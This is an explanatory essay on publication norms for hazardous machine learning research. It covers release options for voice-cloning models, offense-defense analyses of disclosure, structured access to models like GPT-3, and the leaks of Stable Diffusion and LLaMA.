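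Reducing one hazard can make another worse. If researchers keep quiet about voice-cloning fraud, fewer criminals will think of it, but phone companies will also have less reason to stop callers from faking their numbers. Columbia Journalism Review describes a case from June 2019 in which publicity both drew people to a harmful tool and led to action against it. The technology site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into realistic nudes. So many people then visited the app's website that it temporarily went down. The programmer withdrew the app a day after the report, and GitHub and Discord, which had hosted copies, moved to ban it.

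### From a new capability to regular misuse

Most dangerous capabilities never become common tools of crime. Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the path to harm into awareness, deployment and sustained use, and use voice cloning as their example.

A criminal must first learn that voice cloning exists and believe it will help. People who already spread edited recordings are likely to notice it early. In a larger organisation, whoever notices it may also have to persuade a superior that it is worth the cost.

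Deployment means turning the capability into something that works in practice. The difficulty depends on whether criminals need a machine learning specialist or just a programmer, and on how much they can reproduce from the published paper, code and models. If they start from a commercial product, they may have to defeat its consent check or remove its watermark. They can use voice cloning in existing phone scams without changing their strategy. In the United States in 2019, callers could also easily make a call appear to come from a relative's number. Researchers have no control over the phone network, so the danger of their work depends partly on other people's defences.

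Criminals keep using a new method only if the returns justify the effort and the risk of being caught. They also need a way to tell whether it works better than the old one, and a gang that misjudges the results may abandon a method that was working.

Synthetic faces show how quickly the deployment barrier can fall. Specialists had been able to generate convincing faces for well over a year before websites let anyone do it with a click. People who ran fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could expose, and generated faces removed that risk. By contrast, Face2Face, which changes a person's expressions in a video in real time, had existed for three years, but its developers had kept their code private and no one had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

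Ovadya and Whittlestone call the movement along this path an access ratchet because people can rarely undo wider access to a technology. They use the idea to answer researchers who argue that a capability must be safe because nobody has misused it yet. An unused capability may be years from deployment, or it may need only a convenient website.

According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page, the company published the speech model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code for generating speech on 5 September, after discovering uses that did not fit its stated intent. Anyone who had copied the code in those eleven days could keep it, and the page still links to the weights of one version.

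### Fifteen practices and six components

Ovadya and Whittlestone list fifteen practices from the three older fields. They then reframe and rename these as six components that machine learning may need:

- release options, meaning the different ways to release something;
- a release rubric, meaning guidelines for when to use each option;
- rubric processes, meaning how to apply the guidelines to a particular case;
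- release coordination, which settles who decides and who gets access;
- release training, through which people learn the processes and norms;
- managing entities, the organisations that run the other five.

The paper does not match practices to components one by one. It does describe timed release as common in computer security, and it bases the rubric and its processes on case-by-case evaluation, so the table marks these two links as "stated". The links marked "inferred" are interpretations based on what each practice does in its own field.

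| Field | Practice | Component it becomes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | Safety procedures | Rubric processes | Inferred |
| Biosafety | Laboratory safety officer | Managing entities | Inferred |
| Biosafety | Training | Training | Inferred |
| Biosafety | Safe design of buildings and tools | Options | Inferred |
| Biosafety | Audits | Managing entities | Inferred |
| Biosafety | Safety levels | Rubric | Inferred |
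| Biosafety | Organisations that define the levels | Managing entities | Inferred |
| Computer security | Operations security | Coordination | Inferred |
| Computer security | Secure-by-design architecture | Options | Inferred |
| Computer security | Coordinated disclosure | Options (timed release) | Stated |
| Computer security | Information-sharing centres and emergency response teams | Coordination | Inferred |
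| Review boards | Case-by-case scrutiny | Rubric and rubric processes | Stated |
| Review boards | Approval criteria | Rubric | Inferred |
| Review boards | Evaluation by outside experts and community members | Rubric processes | Inferred |
| Review boards | Continuing evaluation | Options (periodic evaluation) | Inferred |

Ovadya and Whittlestone did not assess whether any of these practices work in the fields they come from. They warn that people may not follow an existing practice widely or consistently, and that it may not do more good than harm. This is a serious gap in the case for borrowing these practices, because researchers have found little evidence about how well review boards, at least, protect people.

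The paper breaks down only one of its six components, the release options, and describes the other five briefly. The closest thing to a rubric it quotes is a statement by Google, which said that it reviewed research for possible abuse before making it available. Google considered the scale of the benefits and harms, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the risk, but didn't say how it weighed these factors.

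In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (October 2019), Whittlestone and Ovadya turned most of the components into questions and added one about who should pay. They also suggested assessing risks at the start of a project, as review boards do, so that researchers could drop or monitor dangerous work before they had anything to withhold. They acknowledged that this is difficult when a project aims at a general ability with many uses.

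The July paper recommends funding experts to evaluate proposals, so that researchers need not judge hazards outside their own field. It also recommends building shared systems for vetting people who ask for access, to replace the improvised web searches that the Grover team had relied on. It predicts that this would open up some research, because laboratories were already withholding results on their own and had no good way to share them with selected people.

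### What, when and to whom

A release option combines a choice of content, a choice of timing and a choice of distribution. Ovadya and Whittlestone name seven kinds of content:

- a fully runnable system, which may be more or less powerful;
- a modifiable system, which users can change to a greater or lesser degree;
- source code, in one version or another;
- training data, in whole or in part;
- trained models, which differ in strength, in how easily others can fine-tune them and in how much data that takes;
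- a paper or concept, with more or less detail;
- ideas for harmful uses, also with more or less detail.

Researchers can easily overlook the last item, because they may describe possible misuse in order to show that they have thought about it.

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, arranged similar items on an eight-grade scale from a mere idea to a ready-made product. Misuse generally takes less skill at each step. But he placed source code above trained models, and for a large language model the order would usually be reversed, because training is the expensive part. An unranked list is safer here, since the most dangerous item depends on what an abuser lacks.

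There are five options for timing:

- Immediate release happens as soon as the work is ready.
- Timed release happens on a date that the developer sets in advance, to leave time for defences.
- With periodic evaluation, the developer holds the work back and reconsiders at intervals, for example every two months.
- With release triggered by an event, the developer waits for something to happen outside the laboratory, such as another group replicating the work.
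- Staged release provides systems of increasing power, either on a fixed timetable or in response to events, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

Timed release and periodic evaluation can lead to the same delay, but they differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under timed release, the work comes out anyway, which pressures the people who need to prepare, much as CERT/CC's 45-day rule pressures software vendors. The work stays private under periodic evaluation until somebody decides to release it, so a developer who prefers secrecy can postpone the decision indefinitely.

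Developers have four options for distribution. Public access can come with a press campaign or almost no publicity. Under access on request, anyone may ask for access, and the developer decides case by case and may set conditions. Under release safety levels, a person or organisation applies to be recognised as safe at a given level and, after an audit and approval, may use all material at that level. In an access community, research groups that trust one another share their files, usually without formal procedures.

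The safety levels changed meaning when they were borrowed from biology. A biosafety level applies to a laboratory, but a release safety level can also apply to a person. That makes the release level closer to a security clearance, and it does not contain the material once an approved person passes it on.

Five timings and four audiences give twenty combinations for each of the seven kinds of content, and ordinary publication already uses several. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few laboratories always publish runnable systems, many leave out details needed for straightforward replication, and all choose which results to publicise. They do this mostly for practical and commercial reasons.

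### A plan for a voice-cloning model

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has built a model that can read any text aloud in a stranger's voice after hearing ten seconds of it. The laboratory hopes to help patients who have lost their speech, but fears that criminals will use the model to impersonate people's relatives on the phone.

The design resembles one in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia and Zhang, 2018). An encoder turns the recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice. A synthesiser combines those numbers with the text to produce a chart of which frequencies sound at each moment, and a third network turns the chart into audio. Without the encoder, the other two parts can still produce speech in voices the laboratory has prepared in advance.

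| Content | Timing | Recipients | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, with the encoder only in outline | Immediate | Public | Other researchers can examine the method |
| Ideas for harmful uses | Immediate | A trusted community of bank fraud teams and phone companies | They can prepare without the laboratory advertising new frauds |
| Training data | Immediate | Researchers, on request | Outsiders can check the data for bias, but the speakers agreed only to research use |
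| Runnable system on the laboratory's servers | Staged: preset voices, then cloning for patients, then cloning for anyone who passes a consent check | Public, except that hospitals must apply at the second stage | Preset voices provide many of the benefits and impersonate nobody |
| Source code | Timed: after six months | Researchers approved at a safety level | Banks get six months to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity |
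| Modifiable system | Evaluated every two months | Approved businesses, on request | A customer who can change the system may be able to remove its consent check |
| Trained model | Triggered when someone else publishes a comparable one | Public | Nobody can recall weights, so the laboratory waits until withholding them achieves little |

Real developers have made several of these choices. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company released a model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second sample. In November 2023 OpenAI offered customers six preset voices made with professional actors. In March 2024 it let a small group of partners create custom voices. These partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners the voice was artificial, according to OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities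 of Synthetic Voices* (2024). OpenAI also added a watermark and urged banks to phase out identification by voice.

The plan warns the banks' fraud teams on the first day because a delay is useful only if someone prepares during it. If the laboratory kept the model secret for six months and then told everyone at once, the banks would be no better protected than before.

Kyutai (2025), a French research laboratory, similarly released a speech model but withheld the encoder, the part that turns a recording into a voice. It provided a library of prepared voices instead. Mistral, a French company, also left the encoder out of the public weights of a 2026 speech model. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running that model, says that trying to clone a voice produces an error message.

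The consent check in the third stage could follow the method of Lyrebird, a company that offered voice cloning in 2019. Ovadya and Whittlestone report that its users had to speak particular phrases, which made it harder to clone someone's voice from an existing recording. The laboratory could also add a watermark and keep a central record of everything the system generates, so that an investigator could look up a suspicious recording. Ovadya and Whittlestone recommend combining several such measures because none is reliable alone.

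### What an outside copy would change

Suppose another group publishes the weights of its own cloning model in the fourth month. This is quite likely, since even a description of a method helps others build something similar. *Voice Cloning* (2021), for example, presents a system much like Jia and Zhang's but with different network designs.

The laboratory should first test whether the copy is comparable to its own model. The copy may need minutes of clean recording, work in only one language or sound wrong over the phone. If it has any of these limits, releasing the laboratory's weights would still give criminals something new, and the laboratory should keep withholding them.

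If the copy is equally good, the laboratory releases its trained model, as the plan provides, and releases the source code early, because waiting two more months would protect little. It immediately tells the banks that they have less time than expected. It can also warn the public about cloned voices, since the other group has already drawn attention to them.

The hosted system keeps its consent check. Only people who know how to install and run the outside copy can use it, so a website with no check would extend unchecked use to people who don't. The data hazard created by the outside copy does not justify the laboratory adding a product hazard. The training data also stays available only on request, because the speakers' agreement has not changed.

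### Testing the plan against four problems

Ovadya and Whittlestone name four problems that any attempt to limit access must face. The plan deals with some of them better than others.

In the composition problem, two pieces of research that seem harmless separately become dangerous in combination. Voice cloning is an example. Jia and Zhang took their encoder from speaker verification, the task of checking whether a voice belongs to the person it is supposed to. A network trained to recognise speakers became part of a tool that can impersonate them. Under the plan, the laboratory withholds its own encoder, but an outsider could take a public speaker verification network and train a synthesiser to work with it. The laboratory can check what is already public before each release, but it can't know what others will publish later.

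The slow drip problem arises when research advances in steps so small that nobody can say which one made it dangerous. The plan is vulnerable to this problem because the laboratory would release the weights once a public model is "comparable". If public models improve slightly every month, there may be no clear day on which one catches up, and the laboratory can choose whichever day suits it. The laboratory could partly address this by setting a test in advance, such as how often people mistake a cloned voice for a family member on the phone. The threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but the laboratory could not move it later without someone noticing.

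The conflation problem is that the goal of the research may be what an abuser wants. Patients and fraudsters both need a natural copy of a particular person's voice, so making the model worse would fail both. The plan therefore limits who may clone a voice without reducing the quality of the copy. Limiting access is also difficult, because some patients could fail a check that requires the speaker to read out a phrase. Doctors working with OpenAI used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, and such a check could have excluded her. Patients like her need the plan's hospital stage, where a doctor can confirm what the software cannot.

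In the defector problem, some researchers agree to hold back and others publish anyway, perhaps gaining an advantage. The plan covers how the laboratory would respond to a defector but does nothing to prevent one. It may even spread the effect of a defection, because if ten laboratories all promise to release their weights once somebody else does, the least cautious of the ten decides when they all release. A stricter trigger, such as banks ending identification by voice, would avoid this, but the laboratory would then face the disadvantages of secrecy while people used the defector's model.

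Developers may also relax their restraint where no agreement exists. Kyutai, which withheld voice cloning in July 2025, has since released a smaller model that runs on a user's own computer and can clone a voice from any recording.

Ovadya and Whittlestone accept that these problems are daunting, but argue that careful release can reduce harm even if it only slows the spread of misuse. In the constructed example, the defector appears in the fourth month, but the banks have still had four months' warning.

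### Four sources of disagreement

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what to publish. Ovadya and Whittlestone trace such disagreements to differences in values and in beliefs about risks, future needs and efficacy.

Some researchers value openness for its own sake and object to any restriction. In their October paper, Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that most disputes are less fundamental, because people usually value openness or caution for its effects. If they are right, evidence could settle part of the argument. A researcher who values openness because it spreads benefits might accept the preset voices in the example, but one who thinks science must always be public would not.

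People also disagree about how to weigh the risk of misuse against the concentration of power that restriction can bring, partly because they disagree about how soon serious misuse will come. Those who think it is far off may add that dramatic warnings confuse or panic the public. Ovadya and Whittlestone propose standard release practices, perhaps run by outside organisations, to address both misuse and the concentration of power. This would make it harder for a company to use safety as an excuse for secrecy, provided the outside organisation was independent.

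People's beliefs about future needs affect whether they think the system should be built before it is necessary. Those who expect much more capable and dangerous models within a few years have reason to practise restricting the release of harmless ones, which was also why Connor Leahy withheld his weak copy of GPT-2. Anyone who doubts that such models are coming, or that restrictions would work on them, sees only the drawbacks of starting early.

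The disagreement about efficacy is over whether restriction reduces harm at all. One argument against restriction is that if a technology is easy or profitable to build, someone will build it. Ovadya, writing in MIT Technology Review, accepts that this is "not entirely false" but replies that developers' choices affect how and when the technology arrives. Ovadya and Whittlestone also mention spam filters as a possible exception to the argument that openness helps defenders, because the filters reportedly depend on keeping spammers from learning how they work.

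Programs that detect synthetic media raise the same difficulty. Journalists and civil society groups want to use them to check suspicious recordings, but Stray, Ovadya and colleagues warn in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (2021) that wide access can also give adversaries information that makes the detectors less effective. A laboratory that built a detector for its cloned voices would therefore also have to decide who could use it.

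## 2020: whether the comparison with computer security holds

People who doubted that restricting AI research would reduce harm often pointed to computer security, where publishing a flaw usually gets it fixed. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined that comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, posted online in late December 2019 and published in conference proceedings in 2020. They concluded that publishing software flaws often favours defenders, but that nobody can assume the same of AI research.

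They were answering the argument that open release helps people build defences. Those who held this view included Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, which had released CTRL, and Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project.

### What decides who gains from a publication

Swire's model sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what determines those amounts. They begin with counterfactual possession, which means that someone would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. An article explaining how to open a lock doesn't help a burglar who can already open it, or defenders who already know about the weakness.

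The effect also depends on whether people understand what they read and have the skill, money and equipment to use it.

Defenders who know about a danger can protect potential victims only if three more conditions are met. Enough people and money must go into looking for a solution, an effective solution must exist, and somebody must get it to the people at risk at a cost they will accept.

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe write that a publication most helps people of middling ability, who are in what they call a Goldilocks zone. Beginners cannot use the publication, and the most capable groups would probably have made the discovery themselves. For a paper on voice cloning, those who gain most might be a fraud gang with one competent programmer. A ready-made app would also help people with hardly any skill.

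### Why software flaws are unusual

Many people search popular programs for flaws, so an attacker may well have already found any given one. The vendor's engineers know the code and can usually write a patch that removes the flaw completely. They can send it to millions of computers at almost no cost per computer. Some users never install it, but conditions otherwise favour the defender.

A paper on making a virus more transmissible might also prompt work on a defence, but a vaccine can take years to develop and may not work well. Health services then have to manufacture it, deliver it and persuade people to take it. Few attackers could have made the discovery themselves, so publication may help them a great deal.

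In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, using the lock and a few blank keys. Owners could protect themselves by changing their locks or giving up master keys, but this would be expensive to do building by building, and no vendor could do it remotely.

Nuclear engineering has no fix for the bomb, even an expensive one. Someone who reads a bomb design learns little about how to protect a city from it, and more researchers working on the problem would not necessarily find a reliable defence.

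These comparisons are useful, but each field contains exceptions. The H5N1 papers, for example, could also help people who monitor bird flu. A software flaw in a device that nobody can update is more like a flaw in a lock. The same questions therefore have to be asked about each publication, whatever its field.

### What an AI developer would have to fix

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch the way a vendor patches software. A criminal who clones a voice, for example, relies on people trusting voices they recognise. A family that stopped trusting familiar voices would lose an easy way to talk, whereas users lose nothing they wanted when engineers fix a software flaw.

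Developers often propose detectors of machine-written text as a technical solution. Attackers may evade them, as OpenAI's tests with fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 suggested. Even a good detector helps only if people use it, and in his later thesis Shevlane asks whether websites would pay to check everything their users write and whether the users would accept it. He adds that machine-written text may eventually become too similar to human writing for any detector to distinguish.

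The claim that society cannot be patched is too strong if it covers every institution. If criminals use a voice-cloning model to impersonate a bank's customers, the bank can protect all of them from that kind of fraud by no longer accepting voices as proof of identity. Nobody can impose a similar rule on phone calls between relatives, so one misuse of the model may have a good fix and another a poor one.

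### The argument as a calculation

Shevlane and Dafoe describe their factors in words. The two formulas below are a simplified restatement and do not appear in their paper:

- Added harm = (1 − chance that attackers have the knowledge anyway) × attackers' capacity to use it.
- Prevented harm = (1 − chance that defenders have the knowledge anyway) × defenders' capacity to use it × effectiveness of the fix × share of victims it reaches.

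Every input is between 0 and 1. Each result is a share of the harm that fully capable attackers could do if nobody had a fix. The defenders' capacity includes the people and money available to look for solutions. Publication reduces misuse if it prevents more harm than it adds.

The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Software flaw | Voice-cloning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance attackers have it anyway | 0.6 | 0.3 |
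| Attackers' capacity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Added harm | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Chance defenders have it anyway | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Defenders' capacity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Effectiveness of the fix | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Share of victims reached | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Prevented harm | 0.54 | 0.04 |

With these numbers, publishing the software flaw reduces misuse, while releasing the voice-cloning tool adds about nine times as much harm as it prevents.

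The result for the software flaw depends heavily on the share of victims the patch reaches. If that share is below about 0.42, publication does more harm than good. For example, if the flaw is in a cheap home camera and only a fifth of owners ever update it, the prevented harm is 0.15, less than half the added harm.

For the voice-cloning tool, no single improvement on the defenders' side reverses the result. A perfect detector that reached only a fifth of victims would raise the prevented harm to 0.11, and the weak detector would raise it to 0.22 if it reached everyone. But the result reverses if criminals are almost certain to have the tool anyway. If the probability that they have it is 0.98, the added harm falls to 0.01.

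This reversal works only if defenders still lack the tool. If an equally good one is free online, both sides can already get it, and another release changes little. Release helps defenders in this example if criminals can get the tool in a way that defenders can't, such as by stealing it.

The first formula also produces the Goldilocks zone. A beginner might have no chance of getting the knowledge elsewhere and a capacity of 0.05, which gives an added harm of 0.05. An intelligence agency with 0.95 for both inputs gives about the same result. The added harm from the fraud gang in the table is much higher, at 0.42.

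The calculation leaves out time, so it cannot show the benefit of warning defenders a few months early. It can also overstate the harm a fix prevents, by including harm that attackers were too weak to do. Multiplying the prevented harm by the attackers' capacity corrects this overstatement and lowers the two results to 0.43 and 0.03, but neither conclusion changes.

Precise-looking numbers can also discourage people from thinking. In the comments on *Link and commentary* (2020), a forum post about the paper, one reader feared that a published framework would encourage people to tick boxes instead of thinking about a new threat. The post's author replied that the paper's framework mostly helps people organise their thoughts. The formulas are also best used this way, since they show which input people need to investigate.

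### What the argument leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only whether publication increases or reduces misuse, not its other benefits, such as faster science. A developer might reasonably publish something that slightly increases misuse if it also helps many patients. Their argument therefore cannot settle whether to publish, but it does show that developers cannot assume publication reduces misuse just because it does so in software.

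They also set aside the argument that someone else will publish anyway. Their framework counts discovery outside the scientific community, but not publication by another scientist. This makes sense if a whole field is choosing its rules, because those rules would apply to the other scientist too.

A laboratory deciding alone may be unable to stop others from releasing a similar model, as OpenAI was when the Brown students released their copy of GPT-2. It should include the chance of such a release when it estimates what attackers will have even if it withholds its own model. But if every laboratory does this, each can excuse its own release by pointing to the releases it expects from others. The disagreement is partly about whether researchers can keep to a common rule, a question the framework does not address.

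The evidence consists mostly of examples. Because a few contrary cases can disprove a general rule, these are enough to support the conclusion that AI research may differ from software. Showing how often publishing AI research increases misuse would require estimates of the inputs for particular models and kinds of attacker, which the examples cannot provide.

### Replies from defenders of openness

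Zellers's view that defenders need access to dangerous models became one of the main arguments for openness among the researchers Shevlane interviewed between 2019 and 2021. In the *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023), security specialists similarly argue that research into new attacks helps people assess risks and design better defences, though they acknowledge that the subject is sensitive in their field.

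Shevlane tested the argument by asking Zellers to imagine releasing 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests to the public. Zellers agreed that nobody should hand out machine guns to everyone, but said researchers should be able to study them. Shevlane objects that this assumes researchers can find a defence by studying how a weapon works, which is not always true. Another researcher he interviewed made the same point about nuclear weapons, saying that giving everyone the early technology would not have made them easy to stop.

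Zellers also conceded that detectors are not enough, because websites have to use them and the public has to care whether news is real. His reply is a stronger argument for giving researchers access to a model than for letting anyone download it. He gave researchers access to the largest Grover model before its public release.

Other researchers defend openness as a way to find out whether a model is dangerous. A postdoctoral researcher told Shevlane that more people trying different things would give a better picture of a model's good and bad uses. A doctoral student agreed that this clarifies what a model can do, but objected that by the time people discover they can misuse it, everyone already has it.

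Shevlane accepts much of the case for outside study. No single laboratory has as many people to examine a model as the rest of the field. Withholding a model can also prompt others to build similar ones, which can increase the chance that attackers will get one. According to Zellers, OpenAI offered his team only a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld versions of GPT-2, and they could not change how it chose words. They decided they could not do their research with it and built their own model, Grover, instead.

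Some of the researchers thought misuse was not their responsibility. One called it a "policy problem", saying researchers cannot stop people from using a model harmfully. A professor who also worked for a large technology company compared AI to a pen, which can be used to stab someone in the eye, and said society determines whether a technology does more good or harm.

Governments have powers that researchers lack, but a law against voice fraud is also a kind of fix. Its value depends on whether the police can enforce it and whether it protects people in other countries. This reply is about who should deal with misuse and does not show that publication reduces misuse.

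### Models and measurements from 2026

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns two of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors into a mathematical model: whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can put it to use. If a developer withholds a machine learning model, attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random time. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of *λ* per year has a probability of *e*^(−*λt*) of still lacking one after *t* years. Immediate release therefore adds an expected capability of *q* × *e*^(−*λt*), where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. The formula for added harm has the same structure.

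If the model is equally useful to both sides, releasing it adds more to the capability of whichever side finds substitutes more slowly. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After one year, release has added 0.82 to the attackers' expected capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. The reverse would hold if the attacker were a state agency that steals or builds models quickly, because restriction would then mainly delay the defenders.

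Release can help attackers more than defenders if the model is more useful to attackers, even when they find substitutes faster. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5, but get five times as much use from the model. Release then adds 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders. Casual criminals may have almost no other source, so they can gain nearly the full value of a public release.

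Commey chose the inputs for illustration. The full model compares four policies and includes the wider benefits of access that Shevlane and Dafoe left out. Its results depend strongly on the range of values allowed for each input. Controlled access was the best policy in 8 per cent of cases with narrow ranges and 32 per cent with wide ones. Choosing between these results requires better data, and Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured. They include how long attackers and defenders each need to find a substitute, and how much harm would come from people who could cause it only after a public release.

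The software side of the comparison may also be changing. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) say that coordinated disclosure works only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before attackers find it, and users install the patch before someone works backwards from it to an exploit. AI systems make all three conditions harder to meet, because they let many people find the same flaw easily and have cut the time from patch to exploit from days or weeks to hours.

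Landolt and colleagues model a laboratory that chooses when a defender and an attacker each get a new AI model. If both always had the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender also worked faster, but patches still took time to test and install. Giving the defender Mythos Preview about 24 weeks before the attacker, who had only the previous model until then, brought the frequency back down to 0.27.

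These figures are based on estimates rather than measurements of real attacks. The team estimated the models' abilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and judge published test results. They also assumed that a defender needs more steps than an attacker, which is plausible for software but accounts for much of the result.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, measured some of these abilities directly. They gave AI systems matching tasks, attacking and repairing software, in five test environments, using flaws whose solutions were not public. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three, though the two tasks had different standards for success. Telling the systems where the flaw was improved repairs in three environments and made no difference in the other two. Detailed information therefore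 helps defenders, as supporters of disclosure expect, but not in every case.

The experiments also tested whether fixes held. After a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18 per cent). Some intervals covered unfinished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so this is not the failure rate of finished patches. It still suggests that the 0.95 in the worked example would be too high for some repairs made by AI. Heldt and colleagues compared what AI systems can do. Testing the effect of publication would require records of what attackers and defenders do afterwards, like those the honeypot study used for software in 2002 and 2003.

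## 2020 to 2026: degrees of access and weights that cannot be recalled

In June 2020 OpenAI gave customers access to GPT-3, a much more capable successor to GPT-2, through an API and did not publish the weights. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. With GPT-3, it instead decided who could use the model and for what purpose, and it could reverse those decisions later.

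### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for hosting GPT-3. First, selling access would help pay for its research. Second, the models were so large that few organisations could run them, so small businesses would gain more from a service than from the weights. Third, OpenAI expected to respond to misuse more easily, because it could change access to a hosted model but not to a published one.

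OpenAI first offered the service to a limited group of customers. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI asked how risky it was, who would use it and what the customer would do about misuse. It worried most about open-ended applications, which could produce large amounts of text on any subject. Like an institutional review board, OpenAI gave approval in advance and could withdraw it later, but OpenAI was also selling the service.

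Academics could apply for access too. Tens of thousands of people did, and OpenAI started with very few of them.

Hosting its models let OpenAI find and stop some misuse. OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The company could not have done this if the hackers had been running published weights. The hackers may still have moved to another model afterwards.

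### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) named this approach and developed a theory of it in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, people can use a model as a tool without receiving the information they would need to copy or alter it. He compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. Similarly, some laboratories make DNA to order and screen each request, so customers get the DNA without controlling the machine that makes it.

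A developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, either through software, such as an output filter, or through procedures, such as vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from removing the use controls or building a version without them. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of the controls on modification and reproduction, so others can easily remove the use controls.

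Shevlane doubts that a developer can allow harmless uses of a model and prevent misuse through selective disclosure, which means publishing some parts of the model and withholding others. Users who know too little cannot run the model at all, and those who know enough to run it can also misuse it. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT and published it without the code that produces text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, and then they could do anything with it. Shevlane also classes GPT-2's release as selective disclosure, because the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

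OpenAI could instead distinguish between uses of GPT-3. It treated extracting keywords from a passage as generally safe, banned spam, and judged tools for writing social media posts case by case. Customers could also narrow what an application did. For example, a customer could limit a chatbot to mathematics by putting each user's question after a few examples in which the chatbot answered mathematics questions and declined political ones. OpenAI could watch for customers who later loosened these limits.

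Some products, such as self-driving cars, need a local copy of the model because they cannot depend on a constant internet connection. Shevlane describes experimental protections for such copies, including models that stop working properly if someone changes their weights and models that perform well only with a secret key. He still expects software on other people's machines to be difficult to control.

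Structured access makes outside research harder, but a researcher could still send the developer a program that examines the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Shevlane also suggests a shared host for laboratories that cannot afford their own service. Its expert staff would decide who gets access to what.

One objection to controlling access is that it gives power to the companies that own the models. Shevlane replies that people who download a model gain the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. Wide access may not make power more equal either. Handcuffs, for example, are easy to buy but mostly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. His solution is for governments or independent bodies to set the rules of access. Without such rules, the objection still holds, because someone with a local copy doesn't need the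 company's continued permission, and that independence has some value even if it brings no influence over other users.

### Six levels of release

In 2023 Solaiman arranged the options on a gradient from fully closed to fully open. The table simplifies it.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See whatever examples the developer shows | All outside use | Google's image generator Imagen |
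| Staged | Study each version as it appears | Use of the versions not yet released | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter requests and see the results | Changes to the model and use by banned accounts | The image generator Midjourney |
| API | Build products, test at scale and sometimes fine-tune | Direct copying of the weights and excessive requests | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model | Access to parts it withholds, such as the training data | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
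| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the data and code | Almost nothing | The language model BLOOM |

More open levels allow more outside scrutiny and give the developer less control. The second level, staged release, doesn't quite fit the scale because it concerns timing and can be combined with any kind of access. OpenAI, for example, staged the release of its image generator DALL·E 2, moving from hosted access to an API after seven months.

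Withholding a model's weights doesn't keep everything about it secret. Solaiman mentions that outsiders worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models by running standard tests through the API.

### Two models that leaked

Unlike staging by size, staging by distribution gives a few people the full model first. Any of them can then give it to everyone else, a risk OpenAI had warned about during GPT-2's release.

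In August 2022, Stability AI was preparing to publish Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. Approved researchers could also download the weights, which ran on a consumer graphics card. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

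Users of the forum 4chan reportedly used the leaked Stable Diffusion model to make pornographic fakes of celebrities, in an incident dated 17 August (AI Incident Database, *Incident 314*). The official release came on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), so the leak seems to have shortened the restricted stage by at least five days.

Stability AI's chief executive called the leak "unfortunate" and pointed to the software's filter for offensive images. Mind Matters (2022) objected that users could turn the filter off. They could also do so in the official release, which came less than a week later and would have made the same fakes possible, so the decision to publish the weights mattered more than the leak.

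In 2023 a leak did more damage to a developer's plans. Meta wanted to give LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that soon after applications opened, a 4chan user posted a link to the whole package. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. The release had become public, and Meta could not reverse it because of the access ratchet.

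### The case for open weights and the marginal-risk test

By 2024 many developers were publishing weights deliberately. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that open weights can support innovation, competition and transparency, and let more people share in decisions about AI. It accepts that the properties behind these benefits also create risks.

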